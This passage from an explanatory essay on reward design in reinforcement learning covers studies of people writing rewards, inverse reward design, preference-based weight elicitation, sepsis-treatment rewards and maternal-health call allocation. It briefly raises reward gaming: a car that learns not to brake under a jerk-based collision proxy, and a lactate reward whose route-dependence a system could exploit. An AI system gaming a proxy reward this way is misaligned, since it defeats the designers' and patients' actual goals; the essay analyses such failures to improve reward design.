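| Participant 20, tried | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Participant 20, submitted | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

The best policy under Participant 25's reward function is to drink forever and never eat. The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being hungry is better than being thirsty. This ranking sounds sensible, but an RL algorithm adds up the rewards from every step. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller grid. A successful trip from the water to the food and back earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps: nine steps to the food at 0.3 each, about ten meals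 at 1 each before thirst returns, and nine steps back at −1 each. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking for 28 steps earns about 4.8 points, even if it is thirsty one step in ten.

Booth and colleagues regard this habit of scoring each situation by how desirable it looks as the main cause of the faulty functions, and they found it in 83% of participants. Some of those participants must also have mentioned how rewards accumulate, because 30% of all participants did. Mentioning it did not always prevent the mistake. Participant 23 pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet submitted a function that gives 0.5 for that condition. When the food is far away, the best policy under this function is to stay hungry.

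The researchers also tested for overfitting by retraining agents on every function a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfit if an earlier function clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. With DDQN, Participant 20's first function in the table led to about 138,000 hunger-free steps, and the submitted one led to about 1,000. Knox said in his talk that 68% of users overfit. In the paper, this is 15 of 22 participants, excluding those who tried only one function or whose final function failed even with the food nearby.

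This test is easy to fail because participants tried about four functions on average and the rankings under different algorithms are nearly unrelated. A random pick from the four would rarely be the best for all three algorithms. The 68% is good evidence that participants' choices didn't carry over to other algorithms, but weaker evidence that an hour of tinkering made their functions worse.

All but one of the participants added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the game's own score. Professional engineers might do better than these students, and the study used only one game. But the researchers told the participants exactly what counted as success, and nobody can do that for someone writing a reward for ambulances or medical treatment.

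Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. An engineer can then tune the second freely and still judge the result by the first. This would prevent much confusion, but the first function must still define the problem correctly.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

An older proposal assumes that designers will make mistakes and changes how the machine interprets the reward function they write. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward function literally, it may drive in.

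In their model, the formula Alice writes is evidence about the reward she has in mind, and it is only good evidence about the places she was thinking of. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ the written one, the probability that she writes $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, J_{r^*}(\pi_{\tilde r})\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy the robot would follow in the test environment if it took the written reward literally, $J_{r^*}$ is the expected return of that policy under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. The robot uses the formula to infer which rewards she could have meant. Suppose the candidates score a square of lava at +1, 0 or −100. The test environment has no lava, so all three give the same return there, and what Alice wrote doesn't show which is right. The robot then plans for the worst of the remaining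 candidates and goes around the lava.

In simulated grid worlds with lava on 5% of the map, robots that reasoned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the formula literally. They also performed better when one of two sensors misidentified lava as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test the method with human designers, and they note that a robot this cautious will also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

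Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, and they are right about the functions that worked with the food nearby but failed with it far away. A robot that knew which layouts the designer had in mind could be more cautious in the harder ones. The approach is less suited to the five functions that failed even in the easy layout, because it assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour where the designer tested it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled designers' errors as random, leaving systematic errors, which include scoring situations by how desirable they look, to future work.

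### Choosing weights by asking questions

The alternative is to help people write a better formula in the first place. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step procedure for people with no training in RL. Knox had sketched a similar procedure in his talk, where he said the field had no best practices yet.

The first step uses a method from the decision theorist Ralph Keeney. The designer lists everything the system should achieve and asks why each item matters, until only fundamental objectives are left. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to saving time, and "avoid tolls" reduces to saving money. The designer then chooses a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars.

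This is harder for some objectives than for others. Shi and Knox give the example of measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). But braking hard to avoid a pedestrian also causes a high peak, so a car trained on this measure might learn not to brake. They recognise that systems can game such proxies and advise using several at once.

The second step removes duplicates. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each quantity to those it affects, and scores each quantity by how hard it is to measure. A quantity is covered if the designer measures it, or if every quantity that points to it is covered. Suppose fuel and tolls together determine the cost of a trip, and the difficulty scores are 5 for the trip's cost, 1 for fuel and 2 for tolls. The easiest way to cover the trip's cost is to measure fuel and tolls, for a total of 3. Shi and Knox show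 that finding the set with the lowest total for a whole graph is equivalent to a standard network flow problem, which computers solve quickly.

This step resolves the double counting found in driving rewards. But it assumes that the designer knows the causes, and it can replace an outcome with its causes. That is harmless for fuel and tolls, which add up. But if collision risk depends on speed and distance in combination, a weighted sum of the two can't reproduce it, even though the risk counts as covered in the graph.

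The third step sets the weights. Take a car whose reward function has two terms, trip time and trip cost:

$$R = -w \times \text{minutes} - (1-w) \times \text{dollars}$$

At the start, $w$ could be anything between 0 and 1. The designer makes up two trips that would score equally if $w$ were in the middle of that range and asks the person which one they would rather take. The answer rules out half of the range. In the example below, the slower trip always takes 30 minutes and costs $10.

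| Faster trip | Choice | Remaining range for $w$ | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes for $20 | Slower | 0 to 0.5 | Under $60 |
| 15 minutes for $15 | Faster | 0.25 to 0.5 | $20 to $60 |
| 20 minutes for $16 | Slower | 0.25 to 0.375 | $20 to $36 |
| 19 minutes for $15 | Faster | 0.3125 to 0.375 | $27 to $36 |

The first faster trip saves 10 minutes for an extra $10. Turning it down means a minute is worth less than a dollar, so $w$ must be below 0.5. After four answers, the range of possible values for $w$ is one sixteenth of its original width. With more than two outcomes, the possible weights fill a region in several dimensions, and each question cuts through a point near its centre. For $n$ outcomes, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to $n \log(n/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer will tolerate.

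Because the trips are invented, the designer can choose convenient numbers and never has to ask about something earlier answers have already settled. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage because the answers can never contradict one another. But it also prevents the procedure from detecting mistakes. Suppose someone who values an hour at $300 misreads the first question and picks the slower trip. They will choose the faster trip every time afterwards, and the estimate will rise towards $60 and stay there. Repeating a few questions would be an easy safeguard.

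The procedure also assumes that the reward is linear, so ten minutes are worth the same to someone out for a drive as to someone about to miss a flight. The questions compare only trips whose outcomes are certain. A system that maximises the expected reward treats a certain 30-minute trip and a coin toss between 10 and 50 minutes at the same price as equally good, but the person may not. In an earlier sketch, Knox had also asked designers to match people's rankings of gambles. All the answers must come from one person or program with consistent preferences. Shi and Knox prove results about the procedure's speed and the number of questions it needs, but they report no experiment and haven't tried the procedure with people.

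### A score for agreement

A designer who already has a reward function may simply want to know how well it matches what somebody wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles over them, and the designer ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau again, in a version that allows for ties:

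$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

They apply it to Knox's driving example. The four items are arriving, staying parked, crashing, and the trip with a 10% chance of a crash, which make six pairs. The reward function orders five pairs as a sensible person would but ranks the risky trip above staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because all pairs count equally, a designer would still have to look at the pairs themselves to see that the wrong one involves a 10% chance of a crash.

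Calculating the coefficient requires no training and no "true" reward function to compare against. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change it, and neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories start from the same mix of situations.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 RL practitioners on the Hungry-Thirsty game. Each participant saw 12 trajectories that a "domain expert" had supposedly ranked, then chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the functions, participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With the coefficient they were right 93% of the time, and 95% when they also had a chart comparing the rankings. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.2 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

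The researchers used a formula instead of a human expert to rank the trajectories. It counted the steps without hunger, the same measure they used to decide which agents were better, so the coefficient gave participants a strong clue to the right answer. The experiment shows that practitioners find reward functions hard to read and can use such a clue. It doesn't show how well the method works with rankings from a real doctor or driver, who might be inconsistent or mistaken. Participants also chose between existing reward functions rather than writing their own.

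### Preferences over imagined outcomes

Ranking trajectories requires examples, and trying out bad pandemic policies to collect them could harm people. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses imagined trajectories instead. In the first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The conversation produces a short list of measurable outcomes and a guess at the range of each. For a pandemic, the list might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.

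In the second stage, the program creates imagined pandemics by drawing random totals from these ranges. One might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown, and another more cases with looser rules. The program looks for a pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still possible, and asks which pandemic is better. The two differ in at most two outcomes, which should make them easier to compare. This is close to Shi and Knox's third step, with a language model doing much of the first.

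Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes and highway traffic. For each task, they took two existing reward functions as targets and used Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient to measure how closely EARS reproduced each target's ranking of 500 simulated trajectories. When they used the target function to answer 2,000 questions, with some random errors, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin targets. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers needed a translation of the target function to answer questions about imagined trajectories, and they fitted it to the same 500 trajectories they used for the evaluation.

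In a second test, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goals that a careful person might have written. The researchers compared EARS with a direct method, in which a language model wrote the reward function from the same description. On the insulin target concerned with health risks, EARS scored 0.85 and the direct method 0.27. EARS led by less on one of the pandemic targets, 0.74 to 0.68. On the traffic target that balances speed against safe distances, EARS scored about zero and the direct method 0.27. Asking for comparisons instead of a formula seems to help in most of these cases, but a designer with no target function to check against wouldn't know where it had done worse.

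No human stakeholder answered any of the questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't yet know whether people can reason sensibly about imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. Answering two thousand questions at ten seconds each would also take a person more than five hours.

A high score means only that the learned function resembles the target. The second insulin target puts a price on insulin and on dangerously low blood sugar, and adds a very large penalty if the patient dies, but it does not penalize high blood sugar as long as the patient survives. It might therefore suit whoever pays for the insulin better than the patient. EARS reproduced this target's ranking with a score of 0.89 in the test with written descriptions.

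### Agreement with whom

All of these methods aim to match one person's intentions or a single agreed ranking. Suppose a passenger ranks three routes by speed, and the residents along the fastest route rank them in the opposite order. Whenever a reward function agrees with the passenger about a pair of routes, it disagrees with the residents. Its coefficient for the residents is therefore the negative of its coefficient for the passenger, such as −0.33 and 0.33, and the average is zero for every reward function. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work.

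Shi and Knox's questions have the same problem. If one person values an hour at $30 and another at $70, they give opposite answers to the first question in the table, and no weight satisfies both. People can also disagree earlier, about which objectives to list. Shi and Knox's driving example lists time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort, which is reasonable from a passenger's point of view. The residents might have added noise or the speed of traffic past their homes. Someone has to decide before the first step whether to ask them, and the procedure includes no guidance on that.

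## Sepsis treatment: a reward built on survival and lab values

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail, and a leading cause of death in intensive care. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too little of either can leave organs short of blood, but both can also do harm. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients end up with too much fluid, which can cause respiratory failure. Doctors have no agreed rule for choosing doses, so researchers have tried to find one with RL.

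A learning system can't experiment on critically ill patients, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did and what happened next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive care stays. The records covered up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and 48 hours after it, divided into four-hour windows. In each window, the system receives 48 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and lab results, and recommends one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

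### Survival alone

The best known of these systems is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes its reward as +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis, −100 if the patient has died, and zero before then. With only two outcomes, there are no relative weights to choose. Apart from a slight discount for time, the expected return depends only on the probability of survival. A reward of ±1, which Liu and colleagues used, ranks policies the same way as ±100.

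The designer still has to choose when to measure survival. Raghu and colleagues reward survival to the end of the intensive care stay, so a patient who dies two weeks after leaving intensive care counts as a success under their reward but a failure under the AI Clinician's.

As in driving, a reward that comes only at the end gives the system little to learn from. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 steps from 21,189 stays, so only about one step in 16 carried a reward. When a patient dies after three days of treatment, it is hard to tell which decision was responsible, as Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Riachi and colleagues consider survival rewards simpler and less likely to misstate the goal, but note that they require more data and make it harder to estimate how good a policy is.

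### Adding organ failure and lactate

Raghu and colleagues added a reward in every window, based on two proxies for the patient's health. The SOFA score grades the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues don't get enough oxygen. With Δ for the change since the previous window, the reward is

$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}] \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

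The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points. At the end, the system receives +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not.

These constants determine how much each outcome counts relative to the others. The last column below gives the fall in the probability of survival that would reduce the reward by the same number of points.

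| Event | Points | Equivalent in SOFA points | Equivalent fall in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient dies instead of surviving | −30 | 240 | 100 percentage points |
| SOFA rises by 1 | −0.125 | 1 | 0.4 |
| SOFA rises from 0 to 24 | −3 | 24 | 10 |
| SOFA stays the same, above 0, for a day | −0.15 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Lactate rises by 1 in one window | −1.52 | 12 | 5 |
| Lactate rises by 5 in one window | −2.00 | 16 | 7 |

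The difference in reward between survival and death equals the effect of a 240-point change in SOFA, ten times the length of the scale, so the SOFA term can rarely outweigh survival. A one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, half the scale, and a lactate rise of only 0.06 cancels the reward for a one-point improvement in SOFA.

This depends on the units, which the paper does not state. The table assumes raw SOFA points and lactate in millimoles per litre, the usual hospital unit. If lactate were instead in milligrams per decilitre, the numbers would be nine times as large, and a rise of 1 millimole per litre would lower the reward by the full 2 points. If the researchers first rescaled lactate to run from 0 to 1, as Peng and colleagues did with their measurements, even the largest possible rise would lower the reward by only 1.52 points, and ordinary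 rises by far less. Raw values seem more likely, because Raghu and colleagues say they chose tanh to cap the effect of unusually large changes, and no change on a scale from 0 to 1 would come near the cap.

The two proxies also behave differently over a whole stay. Apart from the small penalty for an unchanged score, the total reward for SOFA depends only on the first and last scores, so going from 10 to 4 adds 0.75 points by any route. The total for lactate also depends on the route, because tanh shrinks large changes more than small ones. If a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, the jump subtracts 2.0 points and the recovery adds 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the return is 4.1 points higher than if it had never moved. Ignoring discounting, that is worth as much as a 14-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

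Riachi and colleagues note that this reward lacks the potential-based form that ensures reward shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, and the lactate example shows one consequence. None of the sepsis papers reports a system that exploited the reward in this way. Doses of fluid and vasopressor probably don't control lactate precisely enough to make that easy.

### Where the constants came from, and where they went

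Raghu and colleagues write that they "experimented with multiple parameters" before settling on these. They wanted the intermediate rewards to be small enough not to outweigh the final one, and they found that final rewards of ±15 helped keep the neural network stable. They chose the rewards by trial and error and don't report asking anyone how much organ failure is as bad as a given risk of death.

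Later papers have adopted the formula. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) reuses the values −0.025, −0.125, −2 and ±15. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a newer version of the database. In May 2026, Wu, Yan and colleagues used the same SOFA and lactate terms to train a language model to recommend doses (*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*). They credit the design to Raghu and colleagues and add a penalty for breaking treatment guidelines.

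The origin of the weights is less clear in Xu and colleagues' 2025 paper than in the 2017 paper. Xu and colleagues call them "predefined constant weights by clinicians" and say clinicians also set the final reward, a constant, but they don't give any of the values or explain how the clinicians chose them. The two accounts may be compatible, since Raghu's co-authors included intensive care doctors and Xu and colleagues may have consulted others. But a reader of the 2025 paper would probably imagine doctors weighing lactate against survival, while the 2017 paper describes researchers adjusting numbers until training went well.

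### How much the reward changes the treatment

Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They first trained a system on survival alone, with +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Then they added a reward for each time window in which the patient's predicted risk of death fell, and a penalty when it rose. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours. The system also recommended vasopressors less often for patients with sepsis or septic shock, its most dangerous form. The share of doctors' actual decisions rated clearly worse than the system's own fell from 69.9% to 64.0%.

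The system keeps whatever points it has earned by the last window, just as the crashed car keeps its points for progress under the CARLA function. If two surviving patients started at the same predicted risk but ended at 5% and 45%, the system's rewards for them differ by 0.4 points, a fifth of the difference between the rewards for survival and death. One could defend this as a crude measure of patients' condition when they leave, though Liu and colleagues present it as a short-term treatment goal.

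Peng and colleagues based the reward on changes in the predicted odds of death, with no separate term for death itself. This gives the system feedback in every time window. However, the predictions are based on patients whom doctors treated in the usual way, and as Riachi and colleagues point out, the same lab results might carry a different risk under a new treatment policy.

Sukovic and Radanovic mixed Raghu's reward with a second one for doses that are easy to justify. Two AI agents debate each decision. One argues for the dose that the new system recommends, the other for the dose recommended by a system trained on Raghu's reward alone, and each cites three of the patient's 44 measurements. A model of a human judge then picks the better-supported dose. The two systems recommended the same dose about 49% of the time when the debate made up a quarter of the reward, and 35% of the time when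 it made up all of it. Some of the disagreement may be noise from training, and even a neighbouring dose level counts as a disagreement, but the choice of reward clearly affects which doses the system recommends.

### Why hospital records can mislead

Doctors give the most treatment to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, so their records show high doses followed by deaths. The records rarely include severely ill patients whom doctors left untreated, so a system trained on them can't learn what would happen to such patients. Riachi and colleagues report that a system trained on the SOFA and lactate reward recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. Its designers attributed this to the small number of severe cases. In a 2018 critique, Gottesman and colleagues attributed it to the lack of untreated cases and to a reward that penalises high SOFA scores and so makes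 aggressive treatment look bad.

With Raghu's constants, the penalty for high scores can only be a small part of the problem. A patient whose SOFA score stays at 20 for three days loses less than half a point, exactly as much as one whose score stays at 1, while a death subtracts 15 points. Liu and colleagues found the same bias against treatment although their rewards don't use SOFA, so rewarding survival alone would not remove it. They estimated that the doctors' policy was not significantly better than one that never gives vasopressors and always gives the least fluid. It is hard to believe that intensive care achieves so little, so the estimate more likely reflects the bias.

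Checking a new policy against old records is also difficult. The standard method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. If the policy agreed with the doctor in half of all windows, independently each time, they would agree throughout a 13-window stay for one patient in 8,192, or about two patients in a database the size of Raghu's. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates relied largely on a model's predictions for this reason and had no statistical guarantees. Peng and colleagues report that Gottesman and colleagues showed that such estimates vary widely and can be badly biased when a policy differs a lot from what doctors do.

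Researchers have responded in several ways. The AI Clinician's designers trained 500 candidate policies and chose the one whose estimated performance had the highest lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Peng and colleagues forbade any action that doctors had taken less than 1% of the time with the 300 most similar patients. Liu and colleagues changed how they grouped patients, so that those in shock were less likely to be grouped with those who weren't. These precautions are sensible, but a policy that has to stay close to what doctors already do has less room to improve on it.

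Many papers also plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the system recommends. Raghu and colleagues found that moderately ill patients died least often when the two matched. That pattern would also appear if doctors gave unusual doses mainly to patients who were doing badly. Sukovic and Radanovic found the same pattern for all of their policies, including those that differed from the original system more than half the time, so it gives little reason to trust any one of them.

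Xu and colleagues estimate that their system would cut mortality from 23.4% to 14.3%. They get the 14.3% by looking up how often past patients with a similar return died, so the estimate can be no more reliable than the reward. It is also below its own confidence interval, which starts at 14.6%.

Wu and colleagues show that a system with a high estimated return can also give more dangerous doses. Their version of Raghu's system had an estimated value of 8.69, compared with 5.06 for the doctors, but it gave extreme overdoses in 1.01% of decisions, compared with the doctors' 0.19%. Their version of the AI Clinician gave them in 2.34%. Their own system gave them less often than the doctors did, in 0.14% of decisions, even though overdosing was not part of its reward. It also followed the guidelines in 98% of decisions, which is less surprising because its reward penalized breaking them.

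All these results come from hospital records and models built on them. None of the studies used a system's advice to treat a patient.

### What the patient might have wanted

A survival reward gives full marks to a patient who leaves hospital unable to speak or walk. In an invented example, treatment A saves 80 of 100 patients, 40 of them with a severe lasting disability. Treatment B saves 78, only 8 of them with such a disability. All the survival rewards above rank A first. Now let death count as 0, full recovery as 1 and survival with the disability as $v$. The totals are

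$$A = 40 + 40v, \qquad B = 70 + 8v$$

A is better only if $v$ is above 30/32, or about 0.94. Anyone who values life with the disability at less than 94% of a full recovery would choose B. Some people would put $v$ close to 1 and others far below it. The designer could ask people what chance of full recovery, with death as the alternative, is as good as certain survival with the disability, and use each person's answer as their $v$.

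The SOFA term doesn't fill this gap because it measures organ failure during the stay, and a patient can leave with a low score and a permanent disability. The reward also has no term for the burden of treatment, so it doesn't penalize days on a ventilator unless they coincide with a stagnant or rising score. Riachi and colleagues mention length of stay and the cost of treatment as further goals that a survival reward can't capture. Both matter to families and to other patients waiting for a bed.

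Some patients don't want every treatment that might keep them alive. If a patient refuses further treatment and dies, a reward based on survival scores that death the same as one caused by a wrong dose. Xu and colleagues exclude patients who had treatment withdrawn. This keeps such deaths from distorting what the system learns about doses, but it also removes the patients whose goals differed most visibly from what the system was rewarded for.

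Several of these papers present their methods as personalised treatment, but the methods personalise only the dose. An 85-year-old who wants above all to go home and a 30-year-old who would accept almost anything to survive may get different recommendations because their blood results differ, but the reward scores their outcomes as if they wanted the same thing.

One alternative is to infer the goals from what doctors do. Yu and colleagues tried this in 2019 for decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. As Riachi and colleagues recount, the seven weights they inferred were very different from seven equal weights, but systems trained on the two sets matched the doctors' decisions about equally often, both on ventilation (99.6% and 99.7%) and on sedation (54.2% and 53.5%). The records therefore could not show which weights were right. Even the right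 weights would describe the doctors' priorities, and copying those makes it harder to improve on current practice.

Cheng and colleagues, also in 2019, built a system that decides when to order blood tests, with separate rewards for useful information and for saving money. The balance between these rewards matters to patients too, because frequent blood tests are uncomfortable and can lower haemoglobin. The researchers adjusted the balance until the system ordered about as many tests as the doctors had.

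Sukovic and Radanovic's debate is designed to learn from human judgements, but their experiments used no human judges. They assumed that a judge would always prefer the dose the doctor actually gave over a randomly chosen alternative, and trained the judge model on those assumed preferences. They describe this as a stand-in and expect real judges to disagree with one another.

None of these papers describes asking patients or their families what they wanted from treatment. Many septic patients are too ill to answer, but researchers could ask sepsis survivors or relatives the question about disability. The papers on the SOFA and lactate reward don't report asking either group.

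## Calls to expectant mothers in India: dividing scarce help between groups

A sepsis policy chooses doses for one patient at a time, and giving one patient more fluid takes nothing away from the next. When there are too few callers, a phone call to one woman leaves fewer for the others. ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, enrols pregnant women and new mothers from low-income communities in a programme that sends them a recorded health message every week. Many women stop listening after a while, so health workers phone some of them to encourage them to keep listening. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of 2,127 women in Mumbai for whom ARMMAN made 71 of these live calls a week, enough to reach each woman about once in 30 weeks. A planning program decides who gets them.

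### What a call is worth

A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to more than 30 seconds of the message, which lasts 115 seconds on average. The default reward is 1 for each engaged woman each week and 0 for everyone else.

Researchers call this kind of problem a restless multi-armed bandit. A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and each woman is an arm that the planner can pull by having someone call her. The arms are restless because women can start or stop listening even when no one calls them. Each week the planner sees who is engaged and picks a limited number of women to call. The probability that a woman is engaged the next week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. Researchers estimate these probabilities from past listening records.

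Nobody can compute the best plan exactly, because 2,127 women with two possible states each have $2^{2127}$ joint states. Planners use an approximation, the Whittle index, which measures how valuable it would be to call a particular woman now. If the planner received a subsidy for every week it didn't call her, her index would be the subsidy at which calling and not calling were equally good. The planner calls the women with the highest indices.

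The index has a simple form if calls help only women who have stopped listening and future weeks count as much as the present one. Let $p$ be the chance that such a woman listens next week without a call and $q$ the chance that she listens with one. Let $k$ be the chance that she keeps listening once she has started, and $w$ the reward for an engaged week. Then

$$W = w \cdot \frac{q-p}{1-(k-p)}$$

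The numerator is how much the call raises her chance of listening next week. Dividing by the denominator accounts for the later weeks of listening that tend to follow. These are three invented women who have all stopped listening, with $w = 1$ as in the default reward:

| Woman | $p$ (no call) | $q$ (call) | $k$ (keeps listening) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
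| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

B responds best to a call, but the planner calls A first because A is more likely to stay. C comes last because she would probably return on her own. If the designer doubles $w$ for women like B, B's index rises to 1.67 and she moves ahead of A. A designer can therefore give a group priority by changing its reward. Under the default reward, every woman has the same $w$, so calls go where they are expected to add the most listening, regardless of how much each woman needs the information.

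### Results in the field

Unlike the sepsis systems, ARMMAN's planners have chosen treatment for real people. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early pilot that used the call records of over 300,000 women to predict who would stop engaging. Calls guided by these predictions raised engagement metrics by 61.37%.

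The bandit planner came next. Behari, Zhang and colleagues report in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) that such planners reduced drops in engagement by about 30% in real deployments, citing *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) among others. The effect on the number of women still listening depends on how many would otherwise have stopped. If 200 of 1,000 would have stopped, a 30% cut means that 140 do, so 860 are still listening instead of 800, an increase of 7.5%.

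*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reviews five years of the project, called SAHELI, and describes a trial with a control group and two treatment groups. Each treatment group received 300 live calls a week for six weeks. For one, the researchers first trained a model to predict listening as accurately as possible, then planned the calls. For the other, they trained the model directly to make good choices about whom to call, which is called decision-focused learning. Because both treatment groups received the same number of calls, comparing them isolates the effect of choosing different women. A comparison with the control group also includes the effect of the calls themselves. ARMMAN eventually deployed the decision-focused version, according to *Beyond Listenership* (2025).

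Listening is only a proxy for health, and researchers have begun to check how good it is. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, surveyed mothers after birth and found evidence that AI-scheduled calls improved their understanding of key health issues. *Beyond Listenership* links the calls to better health behaviours, including taking iron and calcium supplements, and *Decisions and Deployment* also reports statistically significant improvements in behaviour. These studies measured knowledge and habits rather than illness or deaths, but they give better evidence for this proxy than the sepsis researchers gave for theirs.

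ARMMAN and Google DeepMind also ran a field trial of a different bandit, which schedules the automated messages (*Learning to Call*, 2025). This bandit raises fewer fairness questions, since sending one woman's message at a better time doesn't take a live call away from another woman.

### The same reward for women at different risk

ARMMAN gives each woman a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for little schooling, low income and not owning her phone, and has found that the score correlates strongly with later health outcomes. Jain and colleagues learned from interviews with ARMMAN staff that the planner was giving similar priority to women at very different levels of risk. They considered this a flaw in the default reward, because low-risk women have other resources and social networks to rely on.

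They first tried to fix it by hand. They set the reward for a low-risk woman at 0.3 whether or not she listened, and kept the usual 1 for listening and 0 otherwise for a high-risk woman. A call can't change the reward for a low-risk woman, so her index is zero, as intended. But in simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever getting a call. The new formula still maximised total listening among high-risk women, so the calls went to those whose listening was easiest to raise.

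Their alternative, called WHIRL, uses inverse RL, which infers a reward function from examples of good decisions. No expert could write out examples for 2,127 women, so a service call manager instead gives one instruction about groups, such as moving calls from women with risk scores of 0 or 1 to women with scores of 2 or 3. The program randomly reassigns calls in ten weeks of records from the first group to the second. It then adjusts each woman's rewards until the planner would be likely to make the revised calls. The manager sees a simulation of the new policy and either approves it or gives another instruction.

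With WHIRL's rewards, only 7 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of a call. The chances were presumably spread this evenly because the random reassignment treats all women in the target group alike. The manager had asked only for calls to move between groups, so the researchers' choice of method determined how calls were divided within a group. The reward function is also hard to inspect because it now consists of two numbers for every woman, more than 4,000 in all.

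Moving calls often had little effect on listening. When the manager's instruction moved at most 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk women, the high-risk groups got 18% more calls but listened only 0.3% more. An instruction favouring women with less schooling and no phone of their own gave the less educated 25% more calls and 0.4% more listening. The exception was an instruction to favour women whose chance of returning rises most after a call. These women got 260% more calls and listened 11% more. With 71 calls for over 2,000 women, most listening doesn't depend on the calls. Giving high-risk women priority may still be right if each extra message matters more to them, but these simulations measured only listening.

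Instructions can also change what counts as success. Because the messages repeat some of their content, a woman who hears one message every three weeks may learn most of what she needs. Jain and colleagues therefore tried an instruction that shifted calls towards women who had heard none of the last three messages or were about to reach that point. Fewer women then went three weeks without listening, but fewer heard all three messages.

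### From a sentence to a formula

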